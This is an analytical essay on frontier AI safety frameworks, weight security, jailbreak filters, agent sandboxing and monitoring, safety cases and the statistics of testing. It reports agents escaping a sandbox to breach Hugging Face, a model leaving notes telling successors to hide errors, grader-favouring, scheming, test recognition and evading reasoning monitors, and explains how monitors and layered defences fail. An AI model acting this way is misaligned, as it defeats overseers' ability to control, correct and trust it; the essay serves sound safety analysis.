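The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also requires a larger margin. In the illustration, if the model is tested every 6 months, it can improve for 12 months, or three doublings, before the safeguards are ready. The alarm would therefore have to be set at 2 hours instead of 3.4.

### The frameworks at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four thresholds and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which can differ widely. One threshold is reached when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends security so strong that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. For itself, it promises protections that are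 at least as strong as those it already uses to keep its models from helping with known weapons, and that cover more kinds of use.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if it was far enough from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. It now promises to delay development and deployment only for models that pass its threshold for automated AI research. Even then, the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

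Anthropic does not commit to a delay if a careless rival is close behind, though it would "strongly consider" one. It argues that when one developer pauses and others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Campos attacked this kind of exception for competition in 2023. Karnofsky had accepted such escape clauses in early voluntary commitments, though he wanted wide consensus and strong enforcement over time.

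OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules call for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The word "specified" matters because a company can specify safeguards long before it builds them.

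Critical status doesn't rule out a wide release. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't include a capability level at which development stops.

These rules are likely to change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in late October it still classified Terra under the April 2025 version. It has also announced stricter practices outside the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By mid-November, according to OpenAI's *Managing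 frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Google DeepMind published its first framework in 2024. Karnofsky observed that, unlike the other two companies' frameworks, it did not tie each threshold to particular safeguards but let the company choose them case by case. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The second option allowed it to continue without a pause. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so its row in the table shows only the first version.

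| Developer and version | Domains | Thresholds | Forbidden until safeguards exist | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Significant help to people with basic technical training; replacing scarce experts on new weapons; enough access and autonomy to make sabotage plausible; replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Developing or deploying a model past the automated-research threshold, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards | The delay covers both; public risk reports also cover the riskiest internal models |
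| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each domain; for cyberattack, Critical means exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or running a whole new attack from a high-level goal | Deploying a High model; further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Training, at Critical; since 2026, reviews before internal use |
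| Google DeepMind, first version, 2024 (described by Karnofsky) | Biological weapons; cyberattack; autonomy; AI research | "Critical capability levels", such as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Further development or deployment, unless the company adopts additional protocols | Covers development as well as release |

The domains a developer chooses affect which models cross its thresholds. Astra's skill at hacking put it at OpenAI's strictest level, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so an Anthropic model with the same skill would not cross one through that skill alone.

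### Vague thresholds and moving ones

Karnofsky himself complained that the 2024 thresholds were vague. Google wrote of "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI of "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic of a model that would "substantially increase" the risk. He thought the vagueness did little harm while models failed even easy tests, since they were far from the threshold on almost any reading, but that it would become a problem once models passed those tests.

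In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time for automated AI research. The company acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy required one only if the model had crossed the threshold.

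Precise thresholds have drawbacks. Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or set off an alarm too early, and that they quickly go out of date. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it no longer lists the controls that future models will need. This is a reasonable response to the problems with fixed tests, but it makes it more important who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it recommends that third parties eventually decide. For now, its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on its own models. Its board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on risks that other developers create anyway.

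A developer may also redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint, which would prompt further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but would no longer make them mandatory. Anthropic said it had set the original trigger before it understood the threats well. It revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again that July. Under the July wording, AI tools could make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them and still not trigger the acceleration test, as long as the overall pace was constant or slowing.

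Some revisions extended the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for state weapons programmes in March 2025. Karnofsky had also warned that many early tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and if so, it would be a mistake to hold developers to them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his commentary on the February rewrite, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, though people could easily have thought it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

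Anthropic publishes each change to its thresholds and the reason for it, but outsiders cannot prevent these changes. They have more reason to doubt the explanation when a company revises a threshold that its newest model is close to, because the change may avoid an expensive delay, than when it does so years before any model comes near. Anthropic now finds it hard to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, so its revisions are more likely to come when it could benefit from them.

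### Triggers that models have already met

Some people who favour a pause argue that developers should act as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago and now had to keep them. On this view, a sensible commitment in 2020 would have required a pause if an AI system appeared deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so companies should stop development until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have fully implemented them. Borderline cases count too, because developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous.

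The argument relies on an imagined commitment. Its proponents are deciding what people would have written in 2020, already knowing which triggers models later met. Someone in 2020 could just as easily have demanded a halt before any model wrote working software, and today that trigger would look like a poor sign of catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication is better evidence because the company wrote it in 2023 and later decided it was too cautious. But that threshold called for stronger safeguards, with a pause only if Anthropic could not provide them.

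It is harder to deny that models have met the deception trigger. Sceptics could say that researchers set up artificial situations to produce the early examples. The Hugging Face incident also began in a test, but its victim was a real company.

The main disagreement is over whether an old trigger should still apply. A defender of conditional deployment can reply that a trigger is a proxy for danger, and that developers have learned which proxies are good. For example, a model that deceives its testers may be too weak to do serious harm. The other side can answer that people under commercial pressure get used to each new step and find reasons to move the threshold, which is why they should commit in advance.

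Both points are sound, and together they suggest that a developer should have to explain what it has learned since a trigger seemed sensible. Anthropic offered such an explanation for autonomous replication. A convincing explanation is harder to find for deception, because a deceptive model can corrupt the evidence that it is safe, and this problem becomes more serious as models improve. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

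Even so, the fact that models have met a trigger does not by itself justify stopping development. An if-then commitment requires a halt only when the safeguards are missing, so anyone making the retroactive argument must also show that developers' current safeguards are inadequate.

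## Security controls and other safeguards that serve as conditions

Whether developers' current safeguards are adequate depends on the harm in question. A filter can keep customers from getting weapons advice, but preventing theft of the model's weights takes data centre security, and neither safeguard can replace the other. Developers also test each kind of safeguard differently, and some tests give much better grounds for going ahead than others.

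### Protecting the weights

Weight theft disables most other safeguards. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the basic plan of the network) to run the model, and the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By comparison, training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

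RAND's team interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The team sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
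|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight control over who can use the weights, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
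| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave is useful because frontier weights take up terabytes. If the hardware let out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy 2 terabytes, and the security team might notice in that time. Some of the experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

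They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, a rule requiring real protection against such operations before training would in practice ban training permanently.

Level 3 is the first level meant to resist insiders, and an AI agent running inside a developer's systems is in much the same position as an insider. The agents in the July incident read many of OpenAI's stored secrets, and stolen credentials are one of the main routes to the weights that RAND identifies. The published accounts do not mention theft of weights, so the incident is only indirect evidence about how well OpenAI protected its weights.

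Developers test this kind of security by attacking their own systems. From level 3 upward, RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team and giving it access to designs and code. At level 4, the testers also try to extract the weights. A successful attack proves that the system has a gap, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the system is secure, especially against states. States keep their best methods secret, and their intrusions often go undiscovered for years.

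In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Developers do not publicly state which level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker could offer only a personal estimate of those levels. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer meets a condition based on RAND's levels. Until they can, it would be prudent to assume that a leading state could steal a frontier model if it made this a priority.

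Even if a developer protected a model's weights perfectly, a competitor who learned the methods behind the model could train a similar one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of those methods.

### Filters against misuse

Most customers reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the developer can check requests and answers. It usually does this with classifiers, models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway, which helps when a harmless-looking request leads to a dangerous answer. OpenAI also trains classifiers that read a model's internal activity and help interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time, according to its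 *Safety Systems*.

A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will block 95 dangerous requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests will be dangerous. This gives a developer good reason to apply its strictest filters only to narrow subjects such as biological weapons.

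The best public evidence on how well filters work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses and measures how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in an early round of tests, four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times.

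The strongest filters have improved a great deal since then. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, getting around the later model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but the red team still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

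Safeguards have also improved unevenly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the AI Security Institute's red team said one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributed the gains to companies' targeted investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. In 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute announced in February that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

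These times are for a skilled team. Most people who want to misuse a model are less skilled and would probably need longer, and the developer may notice their failed attempts and ban their accounts. But a group that is serious about building a weapon can spend a week looking for a jailbreak, and once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it until the developer blocks it.

Filters of this strength can support releasing a model whose misuse would cause serious but recoverable harm. They are much harder to justify as sufficient for a model that could guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky's condition for deploying such a model was that a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and filters that experts can defeat in an afternoon do not meet it.

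### Access by tier

Cybersecurity requests are particularly hard to filter because a defender looking for a flaw to fix and an attacker looking for one to exploit may type the same request. A classifier cannot tell them apart from the text alone, but a developer can also consider who is asking. It can give the strongest capabilities to a small group of vetted users and keep stricter filters for everyone else.

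Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first to vetted users, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's advanced cyber functions. Restricting access in this way gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before a much larger group can look for them. It also reduces the number of people who could misuse the capability.

A developer can widen access by admitting more people or by relaxing the filters for those it already trusts. In 2026, OpenAI relaxed GPT-5.6-cyber's filters for trusted cybersecurity researchers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's condition for widening access to Astra's cyber functions depends on the company's own confidence, so outsiders cannot tell when it has met the condition.

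A developer could set more measurable conditions. It could wait until filters for the general public withstood a set number of hours of expert attack, or until the makers of widely used software had fixed the flaws the model found. The fixes would reduce what an attacker could gain from the model, though only until a better model found new flaws.

Vetting is difficult to test because a developer learns about a bad decision only when somebody misuses their access. Attackers can also steal a legitimate user's account. Restricted access can therefore support a limited release but does not by itself justify a general one. It also does not protect against the model's own behaviour, which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident.

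### Isolating and monitoring agents

In November 2026 OpenAI described four layers of protection that cover a model's own behaviour as well as misuse: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. How much OpenAI relies on each layer varies with the stage of a model's life.

During research, OpenAI cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, using network barriers to cut off the whole cluster of machines. The sandbox restricts what the model may do, and a virtual machine separates the model's work from the underlying computer.

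A model needs access to more systems to be useful at work. During internal deployment, OpenAI employees can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the policy. At this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. Alignment and system-level controls remain important after release, when customers have the model work on their own computers.

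The shift is hard to avoid, because a model in complete isolation cannot do much practical work. But it means that OpenAI relies more on alignment, which is difficult to test in advance, just as the model gains the access to do more damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The model's persistence at difficult tasks gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

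OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their environments or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This is a demanding test, but a later, more capable model may find a gap that the current ones missed.

Monitoring is meant to catch what other safeguards miss. OpenAI's system starts with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the complete record and decide whether to call a person. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, so the system depends partly on models continuing to reason in a form that monitors can read.

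OpenAI replayed the July attack with the new monitors in place. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test. Monitoring also adds 20% to computation during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

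A more realistic test came by accident on 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through an error in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand around 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

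OpenAI has since introduced a central stopping system called Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing output. A researcher or a monitoring system can withdraw that permission. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), output then ends within 35 seconds, and Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down. The job's own code cannot override the withdrawal. It may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

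The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction to stop. Most of the delay in September came before that point, while people worked out what to do. A fast switch would have helped only if a person or an automatic rule had triggered it. OpenAI has not published independent results on Control Room's performance or said how often it has stopped a job, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

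In 2026, outside reviewers also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. More outside tests are planned. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

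For now, this evidence supports running a model in a closed environment more strongly than giving it wide access. If alignment fails in a closed environment, the developer still has barriers between the model and the outside world. Many of those barriers are gone once staff or customers connect the model to real systems.

### How much several layers add

No safeguard described so far is reliable enough by itself, so developers use several together, an approach known as defence in depth. This helps less if the safeguards tend to fail at the same time.

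Suppose a developer has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attempt gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If every attempt that gets past one layer also gets past the other two, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single layer.

Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 2% of attempts exploit a weakness common to all three layers and always succeed. For each layer still to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 8.2% of the remaining attempts. If those failures are independent, the share that gets through is:

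0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about 2%, or 20 times the figure for fully independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce the 2%, because almost everything that gets through does so because of that shared weakness. The developer would gain far more by finding and removing it.

RAND specifies independent layers because a shared weakness can defeat several layers at once. Eight independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss only one in 100 million, but eight that all relied on the same administrator's password could fail together. In the July incident, several protections were weak at once because OpenAI was running a test with reduced safeguards. Monitoring by other AI models could have a similar problem if the monitors come from the same family as the model they watch and share its blind spots.

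Even a very low failure rate may be too high when there are many attempts. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If that many agents each made one independent attempt against defences that fail to stop 0.1% of attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. The chance could be higher if the agents shared what they learned, as those in the attack did through their message board.

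To measure the strength of its defences, a developer has to attack the whole system at once, with every layer set up as it will be when the model is running. It cannot work out that strength by multiplying the results of separate tests.

### After the weights are out

Classifiers, vetting, account bans, monitors and Control Room all depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. None of them covers a copy running elsewhere, and whoever holds that copy can train away its refusals. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would probably give longer-lasting protection, though a determined user could try to teach the model what is missing. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

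Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep most safeguards in place, so to meet a condition for release it has to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. It also needs a wide margin, because other people can improve the model through further training or better tools.

Theft has the same effect, except that the developer may not know about it and could go on reporting that every safeguard was working while a stolen copy ran without any of them. Halting its own use of the model would not stop the thief. A developer that makes the security of the weights a condition therefore has to meet that condition before training begins, because the weights can be stolen from then on.

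## How a developer shows that a condition is met

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's automatic stop for training runs failed when monitors flagged a breach. Under a rule that required only an automatic stop, the company would have counted as compliant until that day. A useful condition also requires the developer to show that the safeguard works in the setting where the model will run, and well enough given the harm the model could do there.

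When a developer changes a model or how it is used, earlier evidence that a safeguard works may no longer be good evidence, even if the safeguard stays the same. A monitor that catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts by one model may catch far fewer by its successor. A sandbox that contained a model while it wrote code for a researcher may fail when the same model runs for days alongside hundreds of copies of itself.

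### A safety case for internal use

Developers have begun to organise such evidence into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. In its September post on training, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

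Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model, with tools, on the company's own code and servers. The main claim in its safety case has to specify the model, users, setting, period and harm. For example, it might state that staff can use this model with tools on these systems for the next three months, with an acceptably low chance that the model will gain access nobody gave it or weaken the controls on itself or its successors.

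A developer could support that claim most easily by showing that the model is too weak to do such things. The developer of a model like Astra cannot show this, because the model can break into well-defended systems. The developer has to argue instead that the model would not try, and that the company would notice and stop it if it did.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion that a developer must be able to make with confidence. Subversion means a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. The table uses the four claims as sub-claims and adds a fifth about containment. The evidence, assumptions and defeaters in the table are illustrative.

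| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Reviews of the training tasks and automatic scorers; tests on intermediate versions of the model | Reviewers examined enough of the tasks to find the flawed ones | A task in which the model scored highly by getting round a restriction |
| Strong tests and red teaming find no tendency towards subversion | Thousands of runs that gave the model an opportunity and a reason | The model behaves in use as it does in tests | Signs that the model recognises tests and adapts to them |
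| The model has never attempted subversion in internal use | Complete records of earlier, more restricted use | Monitors covered all of that use | An attempt that someone finds later in the records |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | The share of planted attempts that the monitors catch | The model writes out the reasoning that matters, in a form monitors can read | A model that hides its reasoning or can act without writing it down |
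| If the model tries anyway, the barriers hold and staff can stop it in time | Attacks on the barriers by strong models; timed drills of the stopping system | The attackers in the test are as capable as the new model | A new software vulnerability, or a stop that fails |

Laying out the argument like this shows which parts depend on others. If monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning, a clean record in tests or in use is much weaker evidence, because a well-hidden attempt at subversion leaves the same record as no attempt. A weakness in the fourth sub-claim therefore weakens the second and third as well.

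The third sub-claim also cannot support the first decision to allow internal use, because the model has no record yet. The developer could start with a small trial in a closed environment, or treat a clean record as a condition for continuing. The sub-claims also set different standards. One attempt at subversion in internal use would refute "never", whereas Apollo asks only that tests "suggest" the model has no tendency towards subversion.

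Researchers have already found some of the defeaters. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's request as reinforcement learning continued. A developer with results like these has to explain why its latest training run did not reward the same behaviour.

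### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case for training has to address alignment training, containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, people and AI agents should search the training data for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and fix those tasks. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set the rates at which this blocks the run. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders. Otherwise the model could earn points for reasoning that merely looks good, and would learn to write that instead of what it plans to do.

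For containment, teams should use intermediate versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. Monitors should catch nearly every instance of the known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the company would then judge the case. Another employee writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, the company must immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected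 run. The leaders responsible for a run are also held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to train a model. A run starts or continues only if every reviewer accepts the case for it, so missing evidence leads to a halt. Advocates of a pause want the same default. But giving each reviewer a veto doesn't settle how small the risk must be. Two reviewers who agree on the evidence can vote differently if one accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and the other only 1 in a million. The reviewers also work for the company, which loses money if a run is delayed.

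OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary that is often harsh on AI companies, thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of where things stood.

### What a clean test record can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests in which nothing went wrong. Simple statistics limit what these tests can show.

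Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the developer runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would come up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate that high. At a million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean runs.

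The number of test runs needed depends on the harm. One wrong answer in 1,000 may be tolerable in a tool that drafts emails. For the internal model in the example, suppose that staff start 10,000 sessions a day and the company will tolerate one serious intrusion a year. That is one in 3.65 million sessions, and supporting a rate that low would take about 11 million test sessions without a serious intrusion. An agent's session can last hours, so no developer is likely to run that many realistic ones for every new model. Developers could run fewer sessions by testing several safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates, but this works only if the safeguards fail independently.

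The bound also rises when the tests miss failures or repeat the same scenarios. If the software that checks the results detects only half of the failures, the developer has to divide the bound by that share, and 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 500. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the scenario largely determines what the model does, the developer has closer to 100 tests, and the bound is about 3%.

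A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Developers will usually want to fix the fault and test again. If they train the model on the failure and repeat the same tests, a second round without failures is weak evidence, because the model may have learned to pass those tests without losing the underlying tendency.

Even a perfect random sample can miss rare situations. If a model always fails on a kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests, a developer that draws 3,000 tests at random from real use has a 74% chance of not including any. At a million uses a day, the model would fail this way about 100 times daily. Tests that the developer writes itself may miss such requests more often, since it has to think of them first.

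OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. The company therefore combines fixed tests for known problems, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The search is the best of the three for finding rare failures because it targets them instead of relying on chance. For the same reason, a search that finds nothing does not give a failure rate, and the 3/n formula does not apply to it. Such a result shows that failures were hard for that searcher to find in the time it had.

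### Models that recognise tests

The statistics apply to real work only if the model behaves the same way in tests. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, may behave differently during one.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train away scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Then they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

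Rare, serious failures remained after the thirtyfold fall. OpenAI also warned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, so the test scores alone are not enough to establish that the training made them more honest.

Later models have made the problem harder. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, while the two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Thezvi took this as a sign of losing ground, because a similar score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is better at recognizing tests.

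Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use. Only the other 300 tests are informative, so the bound rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. If the model recognises all 3,000, there is no bound. The developer cannot simply discard the recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

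Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it than in production. OpenAI studied models that often engage in metagaming, which means working out that they are in a test and adjusting their behaviour. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test seem to explain part of the gap. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production.

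The tests still rank models usefully, but a safety case has to show that the failure rate in real use is low enough. The result also concerns obedience to warnings, so it gives little reassurance about a deceptive model, which would have a reason to behave best when its inputs suggest it is being observed.

When developers doubt a model's behaviour in tests, they turn to its written reasoning, which is also becoming less dependable. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to the system card. The commentator thezvi writes that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects monitoring of the reasoning to lose most of its value soon in the cases that matter most.

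In the example, this weakens the sub-claim that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, which makes every clean record from those monitors weaker evidence of safety. The developer would have to rely more on the barriers around the model, which must be loose enough for the model to do useful work. Some people conclude that developers cannot get adequate evidence for the most capable models, and this is one of the main arguments for a pause.

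### Who judges the evidence

Whether a safety case is persuasive depends partly on who judges it. OpenAI says its decisions on whether to move a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Members of these groups can see a great deal, but outsiders have to trust their account of it.

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testers also learn little from a finished model about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

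In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same kind of access on 12 September.

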